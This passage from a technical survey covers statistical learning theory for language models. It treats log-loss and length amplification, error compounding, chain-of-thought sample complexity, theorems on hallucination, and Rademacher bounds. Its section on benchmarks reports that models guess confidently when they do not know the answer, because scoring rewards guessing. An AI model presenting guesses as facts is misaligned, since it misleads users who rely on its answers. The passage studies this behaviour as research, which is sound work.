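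KL divergence, by contrast, can grow with the response length H even in the well-specified case. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a class with a single parameter for which, with probability at least 1/4, the KL divergence is at least H/(4n). This happens because a training set of n examples may well contain no prompts of a kind that makes up about 1/n of the data. The model may then add a constant amount of KL divergence on every token of its response to such a prompt, which adds a term of order H/n to the average. The total variation distance hardly changes, because these prompts are so rare.

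### When it does not

The distribution of internet text is probably too complicated for any model of limited size to match exactly. If so, the problem is misspecified and the length-free guarantee no longer applies. Rohatgi and colleagues show that even when the best model in a class is within ε² of the truth in squared Hellinger distance, log-loss training can select one whose squared distance is of order ε²H, up to the maximum possible value.

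Training on log-loss can select the worse of two models. Suppose every text is 1,000 tokens long. Model A is essentially exact on 99.9% of texts but loses 5 nats per token on the rest, so its average loss is 5 nats per text and its total variation distance is about 0.001. Model B loses 0.004 nats per token on every text, or 4 nats per text. If B's errors resemble those of the biased coin, its total variation distance is about 0.84. A would be better for almost any use, but training selects B because log-loss penalizes A's rare failures in proportion to their length.

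Enough data removes this amplification in principle. Rohatgi and colleagues use the ρ-estimator, which compares every pair of models on whole texts using a bounded score, so one badly predicted text cannot dominate the comparison. Its error is at most a constant times that of the best model in the class, but searching over pairs of models is impractical for large classes. They also prove that any method that minimizes a sum of token-level losses can have an error larger than the best model's by a factor of order H. That proof uses a class with separate parameters for each position and a best model whose squared distance from the truth is only 2^(−H). For 1,000 tokens this is about 10^(−301), so even a thousandfold amplification would be harmless. The simpler result for ordinary log-loss does not depend on such tiny errors.

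Other fast algorithms cannot do much better in general. Rohatgi and colleagues study models that compute next-token probabilities from a weighted sum of fixed features. They prove that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can reduce the amplification to a factor that grows more slowly than every power of H. The assumption is that no fast algorithm can solve a problem called learning parity with noise. In this problem, the algorithm receives many strings of bits, each labeled with whether the bits in certain hidden positions have an odd sum. The positions are the same for every string, and the algorithm must find them even though the labels are often wrong. Partial improvements are still possible. For binary tokens, learning blocks of K tokens together reduces the factor from H to about H/K, but the computation grows very quickly with K.

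In May 2026 a different analysis appeared to remove the amplification. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, measure both the learned model and the best model in the class by the KL divergence for whole texts. Their upper bound, called an oracle bound because it compares the learner with the best available model, has the form

KL of the learned model ≤ (1 + ε) × KL of the best model + a term of order H ln(M/δ) / n.

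The bound requires a limit on how far any model can underestimate the probability of a token. The multiplier 1 + ε does not depend on length, because the chain rule makes the training objective and the measure of error the same. Only the last term depends on length. It grows linearly, but more data can reduce it. Xu and colleagues prove a lower bound showing that this linear growth is unavoidable for some classes.

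They conclude that the amplification found by Rohatgi and colleagues is a product of the Hellinger measure. This is mathematically right, but it does not help someone who cares about the quality of answers. Model B has a lower KL divergence than model A, so choosing it counts as no error. The KL divergence of the best model also tends to grow with answer length. Converting it into a limit on quality again requires Pinsker's inequality, which gives no useful limit once the divergence reaches 2 nats.

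### Must errors compound exponentially?

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, is the best-known advocate of a much simpler argument that long answers are bound to fail. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) supposed that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n. He called autoregressive language models "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He repeated this view in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

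Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and identifies three assumptions behind it: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and the model can never recover from an error. Under these assumptions, an error rate of 1% halves the chance of success about every 70 tokens, and a rate of 0.1% does so about every 700. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun acknowledged in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption.

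The crucial assumption is that the error rate per token stays above some fixed positive level, not that errors are independent. Let e_t be the probability that token t makes the answer incorrect, given that all earlier tokens were acceptable. The probability of a correct answer is then exactly (1 − e_1)(1 − e_2)…(1 − e_n), however the errors depend on each other. This product falls exponentially if e_t stays above such a level, but generating one token at a time does not imply that it will. The well-specified theorem is a counterexample. If the training texts are always correct, the probability of an incorrect answer is at most the total variation distance, and the limit on that distance is the same for 10,000 tokens as for 100. The average error rate per token must then be lower for longer answers. The misspecified case is closer to LeCun's picture, since (1 − e)^n at first falls in proportion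 to length.

The chance of a good answer also depends on whether the model can recover from an error. Miranda suggests a model with two states, on track and off track, and some chance of getting back on track. With an error rate of 0.1% per token and no recovery, the chance of being on track after 10,000 tokens is about 0.005%. If an off-track model has a 1% chance per token of recovering, the chance of being on track is about 91%. Miranda proposes comparing the models with and without recovery on systems that work with a proof checker, but reports no results. Whether recovery is possible depends partly on the task. A reader may accept an answer that contains a slip and then corrects it, but a single wrong digit can make a phone number useless.

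A version of the argument that uses KL divergence has a separate weakness. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* accepts that long outputs drift from the training distribution but denies that this must make them incoherent or false. The biased coin's sequences, for example, are easy to distinguish from a fair coin's, yet no particular flip is a mistake.

### Learning from reasoning chains or only from answers

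Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. In 2025 Joshi and colleagues introduced a way to study how much data this kind of reasoning requires. In their setup, an unknown rule determines the next token from all the previous ones, and applying it H times to a prompt produces a chain whose last token is the answer. They proved that the number of examples needed grows at most logarithmically with H if the learner sees full chains, and at most linearly if it sees only prompts and final answers.

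Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) settled most of the remaining open questions in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*. When the learner trains on full chains, the sample complexity does not depend on their length if the class of possible rules has finite VC dimension. When it trains only on final answers, almost any rate of growth between constant and linear occurs for some class. In the worst case, a chain ten times as long requires ten times as many examples. Full chains help because the learner can check a candidate rule at every step, whereas many wrong rules can produce the right final token.

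Later in 2026 Li found the optimal rate for full chains, which is the same as for learning to predict a single token. Li's method has to construct an enormous graph for every new prompt, so nobody could use it in practice. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, achieve the optimal rate for binary tokens with a much simpler method. They train several models on random resamples of the data, each of which must reproduce every chain in its sample, and generate each token by majority vote. For a class of VC dimension d, the number of chains needed is of order

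(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where ε is the permitted probability that *any* token in a new chain is wrong. This is the same event as in LeCun's formula, and here its probability does not grow with length.

Voting helps because the models tend to make mistakes at different steps, so most of them are right at each step of a typical new chain, even though any one model may fail somewhere. For chains of 1,000 tokens and δ = 0.01, 18 models are enough. Li showed that a single model that reproduces all the training chains can have error that grows with the logarithm of H, so voting does more than simplify the proof. Altabaa and colleagues can compress the vote into one model, but this takes additional prompts.

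These theorems assume that a fixed rule in the class determines every token, but real language models choose tokens at random. Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*, study rules that give probabilities for binary tokens, and measure error by the KL divergence of the final token. They show that learning from full chains to accuracy ε takes no more examples than learning single tokens to accuracy ε/H, because by the chain rule H errors of ε/H add up to ε. Learning from final answers takes at most about H/ε times as many examples as learning from chains to a somewhat stricter accuracy, and some classes require that many.

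In one natural example, a logistic function of the last d tokens gives the probability of the next one. For chains of length d², learning from full chains instead of final answers alone reduces the number of examples needed from about d²/ε to about d/ε, ignoring logarithms. Full chains matter even more for computation. A polynomial-time algorithm can learn from full chains, but if learning parity with noise is hard, none can learn from final answers alone for all chain lengths up to d.

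Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, drop the i.i.d. assumption. An adversary chooses the prompts one after another, and they count the learner's wrong answers. If the learner sees the full chain after each attempt, the maximum number of mistakes does not depend on chain length. If it sees only the correct answer, the maximum grows at most logarithmically with chain length. Dropping the i.i.d. assumption requires a stronger condition on the class, a finite Littlestone dimension. Even the class of simple cut-offs on a line, which label every number above some threshold "yes", fails this condition.

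### The coverage principle

Pretraining usually prepares a model for post-training, and for that purpose the model need not match the data distribution closely. Best-of-N sampling is a simple way to get better answers: a program draws N answers from the model, and a checker selects the best. Reinforcement learning also samples answers, and it makes the successful ones more probable. Both methods can work only if some of the sampled answers are good.

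Chen and colleagues measure this with the coverage profile. For a given N, it is the probability that a text drawn from the data distribution is at least N times less probable under the model than under that distribution. KL divergence instead averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. They prove that good coverage of the answers wanted for a task is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed. If the data distribution gives a correct answer 10% of the time and the coverage profile at N/10 is 0.1%, best-of-N loses at most about one percentage point of accuracy.

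Cross-entropy, the average log-loss, predicts far worse coverage. A KL divergence of K implies that coverage fails for at most a fraction K/(ln N − 1) of texts. With the 10 nats from the earlier example, this bound guarantees a failure rate of at most 10% only if N is at least about 10^44. Actual coverage can be much better, because log-loss training improves coverage faster than this inequality suggests.

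An event that occurs once in 10,000 examples is probably absent from a training set of 1,000, and if so, the model that fits best gives it probability zero. That model's KL divergence is infinite, but its coverage fails only for that one event, with probability 0.0001. The difference arises because KL divergence depends on how badly the model underestimates the texts it missed, which can be severe for long texts, while coverage depends only on how often it misses them.

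The general proof uses the same distinction. If the model covers a training text badly, making it N times too improbable, it loses ln N nats on that text relative to the true distribution. The model with the lowest training loss fits the training data at least as well as the true distribution does, so it can't have many such losses. Each text is either badly covered or not, so the fraction of badly covered texts in the training set is close to the fraction in new data, however large the losses are. For models built from d fixed features, the bound is roughly d/n and depends on length only logarithmically. Part of the bound also shrinks as 1/ln N, so raising N from 100 to 10,000 only halves that part.

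Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph reasoning task and found the same pattern. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to sequence length, while coverage did not get worse. During training, KL divergence kept falling even when coverage got worse, and for large N, coverage predicted best-of-N success better than KL divergence did. A developer who selects the version with the lowest cross-entropy may therefore choose a worse starting point for post-training. The task was small and synthetic, with a known true distribution. Nobody can compute KL divergence or coverage exactly for real text, because its true distribution is unknown.

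Chen and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the model class contains the true distribution and that training finds an exact minimizer of the loss. They also assume that prompts have the same distribution in pretraining and post-training. For models with fixed features, they prove that coverage under ordinary SGD can worsen in proportion to answer length, and that rescaling the gradients removes this dependence. The link between coverage and success is less certain for reinforcement learning than for best-of-N, because the minimum conditions for reinforcement learning to succeed are unknown.

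A model with good coverage can also produce bad outputs almost all the time. Suppose a model follows the data distribution 1% of the time and writes nonsense otherwise. It gives every text at least 1/100 of its probability under the data distribution, so its coverage is perfect for every N above 100. A developer with a reliable checker could get good answers from it by drawing a few hundred samples, but a user who takes its first answer would get nonsense 99% of the time.

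## Theorems on why language models state falsehoods

Language models sometimes produce plausible but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Most of the theorems so far put an upper limit on a trained model's error. A smaller group gives a lower limit on how often certain models state falsehoods, even when their training text contains no errors. The best-known of these concerns facts that appear only once in the training text.

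### Facts seen exactly once

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, study arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from a rule, such as that a woman had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. They exclude arithmetic because a model can learn its rules and apply them to new numbers. In their simplified setting, the training documents are i.i.d., and each contains at most one arbitrary fact, which is always true. The model generates text without a prompt. Possible false statements vastly outnumber true ones. Their most important assumption, regularity, is that all statements missing from the training set are equally likely to be true.

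The theorem also depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala extend this idea to models that generate text. If a model is calibrated, the statements that it generates with probability one in a million each have an average probability of one in a million in the true distribution. Individual probabilities may be wrong as long as the average is right for each group of statements to which the model assigns the same probability. Miscalibration is the total variation distance between the model and a distribution that has the correct average in every group.

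The last ingredient is the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, which I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The missing mass is the probability that the next fact drawn from the true distribution will be absent from the training set. The estimate is the share of training examples whose fact occurs exactly once. It works because any training example can be treated as a new draw relative to the others, and its fact is missing from the others exactly when it occurs once in the full set.

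The share is a fraction of examples, not of distinct facts. If 80 of 100 documents give one celebrity's birthday and the other 20 each give a different person's, the estimate is 20%, even though 20 of the 21 birthdays appear only once.

Let r be the ratio of true statements to false ones, and n the number of training documents. Kalai and Vempala prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 3r/δ − √( 6 ln(6/δ) / n ).

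The missing mass is the total probability that the true distribution gives to statements absent from the training set, and a calibrated model gives those statements about the same total. The model can't use the training set to tell the true unseen statements from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of the probability it gives to unseen statements goes to falsehoods. If half of all posts about people's lunches appear exactly once in the training set, a calibrated model should make up about half of the lunches it describes. With a million documents and δ = 0.01, the last term in the bound is 0.006.

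The term 3r/δ is negligible for lunches but not for birthdays. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so at δ = 0.01 the term is 0.82 and the bound is nearly useless. The bound also does not explain invented references to books and articles, a well-known kind of hallucination, because most publications are mentioned in several places. Kalai and Vempala suggest other causes for these inventions, such as a model's limited capacity.

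### Turning a generator into a classifier

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derive a more general bound that covers both prompts and answers such as "I don't know". They show that generating valid text is at least as hard, in a certain sense, as recognizing it. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| members. The argument without prompts has four steps.

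1. Set up a classification test. Half of the test texts come from the training distribution, which contains only valid texts, and the other half are errors chosen uniformly from E.
2. Use the language model as the classifier. If it gives a text a probability above 1/|E|, classify the text as valid, and otherwise as an error.
3. Consider the errors above this threshold, which the classifier wrongly accepts. Each one adds 1/(2|E|) to the classification error, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|. The model therefore generates these errors at a rate at least twice their contribution to the classification error.
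4. Consider the valid texts below the threshold, which the classifier wrongly rejects. Their probability in the training distribution is twice their contribution to the classification error. A calibrated model generates texts from below the threshold about as often as the training distribution does. At most |V| of these texts are valid, each with probability at most 1/|E|, so valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's output there. The rest are errors.

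Adding the last two steps gives

error rate ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − miscalibration.

Miscalibration here is defined more weakly than before. It is the difference between how often the model produces texts above the threshold and how often the training distribution does. Pretraining tends to make this difference small. If the model produced such texts too often or too rarely, multiplying all their probabilities by the same factor would lower the log-loss, so a model flexible enough to make that adjustment would not yet be at a minimum of the loss.

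The inequality means that whatever makes classification hard also causes errors in generation. One such cause is a model that is too simple. A trigram model, for example, predicts each word from the previous two, so after "completely out of" it cannot use the sentence's first word, "She" or "He", to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". Kalai and colleagues prove that it must be wrong at least half the time on this pair. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter first and answered correctly. The difficulty here comes partly from how models represent text, since a token can contain several letters.

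### The birthday example

Birthdays are difficult because they follow no pattern that a model could learn. Suppose the training set has 100 million questions about birthdays with their answers, and 20% of these examples concern a person who appears only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 20% of new questions from the same distribution will concern someone absent from the training set. For each of these people, the training data contains nothing that makes any of the 365 dates more likely than another.

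On these questions, any classifier is wrong half the time on average. True and false dates have equal total weight in the test, so a classifier that accepts every date, and is wrong on all the false ones, has the same 50% error rate as one that rejects every date. Any policy in between also averages 50%. The unseen people therefore contribute about half of 20%, or 10%, to the classification error. Doubling this gives 20%.

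The full theorem subtracts 2/364, because there are two valid responses (the true date and "I don't know") and 364 false dates. It also subtracts a sampling term of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, which is about 0.015 here. With 99% probability, the model's error rate is at least 18% minus its miscalibration. Kalai and colleagues describe a perfectly calibrated method that memorizes the birthdays it has seen and otherwise guesses dates uniformly. Its error rate in this example is at most 20.1%, so the bound is nearly tight.

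These percentages apply to questions drawn from the same distribution as the training examples. Questions only about Einstein and other famous people should produce almost no errors. When this method gives a date for someone missing from the training set, the date would be wrong 364 times out of 365.

### What the bounds leave open

Some models never state a falsehood. One example is a model that always answers "I don't know", which the theorem allows because such a model is badly calibrated. If the training text answers 90% of the questions, the model's miscalibration is 0.9, and the lower bound on its error rate falls below zero. A model that copies training documents at random also makes no errors if the documents contain none. Its miscalibration is about equal to the missing mass, which cancels the main term of the bound. This model is useless as a predictor of text because its log-loss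 on any new document is infinite.

Kalai and colleagues give a more practical example. A system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer the questions these cover and say "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. Kalai and Vempala likewise warn against concluding from their theorem that hallucination is inevitable.

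The theorems show that a model can't be both calibrated and accurate on unseen facts, but an assistant doesn't need to be calibrated in this sense. They therefore don't support the much stronger popular reading, as in the 2024 *Scientific American* headline "AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating". A calibrated model says "I don't know" about an unfamiliar person only as often as the training text does, whereas a user would usually want it to do so every time. Post-training can change this behavior. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, although multiple-choice calibration is not the same as calibration over generated statements.

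### Experiments on singleton facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the predicted relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They first used bigram models, which predict each item from the one before. The facts were lists of six items from a film database: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. Each model trained on 10,000 of these lists and generated 10,000 new ones. As the share of facts that appeared only once in training rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false statements rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

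The slope of one half is compatible with the bound because miscalibration also rose. The slope also means that the share of singleton facts alone is a poor estimate of the error rate. Miao and Kearns found that the relationship varied considerably between models and datasets, so they treated the theorem as a guide to the direction of the effect.

They then increased miscalibration while keeping the share of singletons fixed. When they counted about 6% of the training examples twice, the rate of false statements fell by half in some cases. Counting every example twice had no effect, because this leaves the probabilities unchanged. Miao and Kearns suggest that repetition makes a model more likely to generate facts it has learned well and less likely to generate uncertain ones.

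The results for transformers were less uniform. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four small models, two from the T5 family and two from GPT-2, on made-up biographies. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut false statements by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, but it would have kept improving without the repetition. Late repetition made both GPT-2 models worse, while early repetition reduced their false statements by only 8–10%. Repetition at both stages did not help any of the four. These results are consistent with the theorem, which allows a miscalibrated model to make fewer errors but doesn't guarantee that it will. The GPT-2 results are more relevant to current language models, most of which share GPT-2's decoder-only design.

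### New statements and false ones

Giving up calibration is not enough to avoid errors on arbitrary facts. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that these errors depend on whether a model makes statements absent from its training set, which they call innovation. If the training set contains only truths, every false statement is an innovation. Conversely, under the regularity assumption, a model that innovates almost certainly produces some falsehoods, whether or not it is calibrated.

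Let K be the largest possible number of true statements and |U| the number of statements absent from the training set. Das and Srivastava show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a model's rate of false statements is at least its innovation rate (the rate at which it produces statements absent from the training set) times 1 − K/(δ|U|). If K/|U| is one in a million and δ is 0.01, then with probability at least 99%, at least 99.99% of the model's new statements are false.

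That figure shows how much the regularity assumption excludes. Language models contributed to new mathematics in 2026, including a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations that becomes infinite in finite time. Such contributions would be nearly impossible if every unseen statement were equally likely to be true. In a test that went slightly beyond the assumption, Das and Srivastava trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the share of new texts closely tracked the share that judges marked as hallucinations. But the judges decided only whether a text could be a review, so the test measured incoherence more than falsehood.

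Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, replace regularity with an assumption better suited to science. They suppose that some unseen statements are plausible candidates, each with a probability between α and β of being true. The expected ratio of discoveries to falsehoods among the candidates a model generates then lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every candidate has a 10% chance of being true, the model produces on average one discovery for every nine falsehoods.

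Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models from two open-weight families to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects. They counted an output as a discovery only if it exactly matched an item in a test set compiled after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Training sets with more singleton facts consistently led to more discoveries. Repeating facts to reduce hallucination may therefore reduce the number of useful new proposals. In fields where proposals are easy to check, it may be better to let the model make mistakes and filter them out afterwards.

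### Validity and breadth

Researchers have also studied whether a learner can produce only valid statements without becoming repetitive or narrow. In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan considered a learner that sees an endless stream of valid strings from an unknown language and never receives feedback on its own output. Classical results show that such a learner often cannot identify the language, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that it can still reach a point after which every new string it generates is valid. According to a summary by Kalai and colleagues, Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues showed in 2025 that, for many classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce invalid strings or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

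The conflict arises, for example, when the valid strings are either all whole numbers or all whole numbers from some unknown minimum upward. A learner that only names numbers larger than any it has seen is always right, but it never produces new negative numbers. To cover all whole numbers, it would have to go below the smallest number seen so far, which might be the minimum. These theorems concern what happens eventually, after an unlimited stream of examples, so they give no sample complexity or error rate for a particular model. Feedback also changes the problem, and in 2018 Hanneke, Kalai, Kamath and Tzamos gave a method that asks a judge whether particular outputs are valid. It needs a reasonable amount of data, but too much computation to be practical.

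### Tests that reward guessing

Models that have been through post-training still make many false statements, even though they could avoid them by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues argue that this happens because the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

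"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the penalty for wrong answers in each question. If a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, then answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is three points.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the incentive on four leading models from late 2025, using SimpleQA's 4,326 factual questions. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if it finds the answers inconsistent. The table gives the results when the question did not mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers are calculated as the difference between the reported scores with and without a one-point penalty.

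| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For GPT-5, the safeguard reduced wrong answers by 30 percentage points and correct answers by 7. Many users would accept that trade, but a developer comparing the two versions by accuracy would choose the one without the safeguard. When the question included a one-point penalty, the safeguard improved all four models' scores.

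This experiment shows what the scoring rewards, but not how much of the models' guessing came from developers' efforts to raise such scores. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, claims only that evaluations encourage guessing and do not directly cause hallucinations. Better scoring also can't show a model which of its answers are wrong. With the safeguard, the models still answered between 9% and 20% of all questions incorrectly.

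### Measured rates in 2026

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, its benchmark of factual knowledge, fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four percentage points. This kind of rate is normally the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, including those it declines to answer. On that definition, GPT-6 Astra gave a wrong answer to about half of those questions, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so almost every time. The gain in accuracy is too small to explain the drop, so most of it must come from abstaining more often, which is consistent with the theorems.

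Such figures do not test the lower bound, because benchmark questions are not a random sample of training text, outsiders don't know what share of the relevant facts appeared once in that text, and post-training has altered the models' calibration. The evidence for the theorem comes from the controlled experiments, which confirm its prediction that false statements become more common as the share of singleton facts grows. The theorem also fits the observation that models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, since these appear many times in any large collection of text.

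A search tool can supply facts that a model is missing. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for a model to contradict a document it has been given, since its output can be checked against the document. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations. They add that a model still scores better under the usual scoring by guessing when a search finds nothing, and that search may not help with errors such as miscounted letters. Neither the SimpleQA results nor the AA-Omniscience figures compare the same model with and without search, so they don't show how much search reduces false statements in current models.

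## Bounds from covering numbers and Rademacher complexity

The lower bounds on false statements apply to a model regardless of the network that produced it, but upper bounds on error depend on the hypothesis class. The finite-class bound, which gave a useless added term of 23.5 for a billion 16-bit parameters, counts two networks as different even if they differ only in the last bit of one weight and make practically the same predictions. A covering number counts only models whose predictions clearly differ, and Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit random noise. The diffusion-model rates described earlier and most capacity bounds for deep networks use one or both of these tools.

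### Replacing an infinite class with a finite list

Two models are ε-close if their losses differ by at most ε on every possible example. An ε-cover is a finite list of models such that every model in the hypothesis class is ε-close to at least one on the list. The covering number N(ε) is the length of the shortest such list, or geometrically, the smallest number of balls of radius ε needed to cover the class.

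The union bound can now run over the list instead of the whole class. With probability at least 1 − δ, no listed model's population risk exceeds its training loss by more than √((ln N(ε) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n). Any other model has a neighbor on the list, and moving to that neighbor changes the training loss by at most ε and the population risk by at most ε. Every model in the class therefore satisfies

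population risk ≤ training loss + 2ε + √( (ln N(ε) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

A smaller radius reduces the 2ε but lengthens the list, so the analyst picks the radius that gives the lowest total.

The simplest way to build a cover is to round every parameter to a grid. With p parameters and G grid values for each, the list has G^p models and its logarithm is p ln G. Trauger and Tewari (2023), in *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, call results of this kind parameter-counting bounds. A recent one appears in *Learning Theory of Transformers* (2026), which covers a class of small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The logarithm of the covering number is at most the number of parameters times

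ln( 1,224,256 P⁴ D²² M²⁶ / ε ),

where P is the sequence length, D is the length of the vector that represents each token, and M is the largest permitted parameter. For P = 1,000, D = 100, M = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is about 205 nats per parameter. A 16-bit parameter contributes only 11 nats in the finite-class bound, so the cover does not help to get a small number for a particular network. It serves to show how fast the error falls as n grows, and *Learning Theory of Transformers* uses it to derive nearly minimax-optimal rates.

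Norm-based bounds limit the size of the weights instead of their number. They usually use a looser kind of cover, where two models count as close if their outputs are close on the n training inputs. Such covers can be far smaller. But models that agree on the training inputs may disagree on new ones, so the argument above no longer works and the proof needs another step.

### Rademacher complexity and symmetrization

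Give each training example z_i a random sign σ_i, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The Rademacher complexity of a class of functions on those examples is

The Rademacher complexity Rad of a function class is the average, over random signs σ_i, of the largest value of (1/n) Σ σ_i f(z_i) that any function f in the class achieves.

A class with a single function has complexity 0, because the random signs cancel on average. A class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the examples has complexity 1, because some function in the class always matches the signs. For M functions with values between −1 and 1, Massart's lemma shows that the complexity is at most √(2 ln M / n), so the Rademacher bound includes the earlier dependence on the logarithm of the number of models as a special case.

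We bound the generalization gap by applying this definition to the functions that give each model's loss on an example. The argument, known as symmetrization, uses an imaginary second training set, which *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) and other texts call a ghost sample.

1. Draw n further examples from the same distribution. A model's average loss on this ghost sample equals its population risk on average. The largest gap between population risk and training loss is therefore, on average, no greater than the largest difference between ghost loss and training loss.
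2. Swap training example i with ghost example i. Both came independently from the same distribution, so the swap changes no probabilities. It only reverses the sign of that pair's contribution to the difference.
3. Decide every swap by a coin flip. This multiplies each pair's contribution by a random sign σ_i and leaves the average of the largest difference unchanged.
4. Split the signed sum into its ghost part and its training part, and let a different model maximize each. This can only increase the total. Each part is now a Rademacher complexity, so the average largest gap is at most twice the Rademacher complexity.

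For a loss between 0 and 1, replacing one training example changes the largest gap by at most 1/n, which keeps the gap close to its average. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class then satisfies

population risk ≤ training loss + 2 Rad + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ),

where Rad is the average complexity over possible training sets. The complexity on the actual training set can take its place if the last term is roughly three times as large.

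This bound is nearly tight for the class as a whole. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, give a matching lower bound, using a version of Rad with the absolute value of the sum. The largest gap between training loss and population risk, in either direction, is on average at least Rad/2 minus a term of order 1/√n. A large complexity therefore means that some model in the class has a training loss far from its population risk, though training may not return that model.

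### A linear class from start to finish

Suppose a classifier with weight vector w gives an input x the score w·x and predicts the label +1 or −1 according to the score's sign. Inputs have length at most 1, and weight vectors have length at most B. The margin on an example is the score times the correct label, so it is negative when the prediction is wrong. The ramp loss is 1 for margins below 0, falls linearly to 0 as the margin rises from 0 to 1, and stays at 0 above that. Every wrong prediction has a ramp loss of 1, so the error rate is at most the average ramp loss.

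For given random signs, let V be the sum of the signed inputs σ_i x_i. The class has to maximize w·V, and the best choice is a vector of length B pointing along V, which gives B times the length of V. When we square V and average over the signs, the cross terms vanish because σ_iσ_j averages to zero for different examples. The average squared length of V is therefore the sum of the squared lengths of the inputs, which is at most n. So V has an average length of at most √n, and dividing by n gives

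Rad ≤ B/√n.

The ramp loss never changes by more than the score does. By Talagrand's contraction lemma, applying such a function to the scores cannot raise the complexity, so the same limit holds for the losses. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class satisfies

error rate ≤ training ramp loss + 2B/√n + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

With B = 10, a million examples and δ = 0.01, the added terms are 0.02 and 0.0015. The guarantee does not depend on the number of weights. Inputs multiplied by random signs largely cancel when averaged, and a weight vector of limited length has only a small inner product with that average, however many dimensions it has.

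### The entropy integral

The sum over a deep network's layers does not simplify like this, so theorists usually bound its Rademacher complexity using covers. For the linear class, using a single cover gives a much looser bound than the direct calculation. *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2021) quotes a known result that ln N(ε) for this class is at most of order B²/ε², times a logarithm. Applying Massart's lemma to the members of one cover of radius ε shows that Rad is at most ε + √(2 ln N(ε) / n). Even with the best radius, this bound shrinks only as n^(−1/4). Even ignoring the logarithm, an added term of 0.02 would require about 3 × 10^11 examples, compared with a million by the direct calculation.

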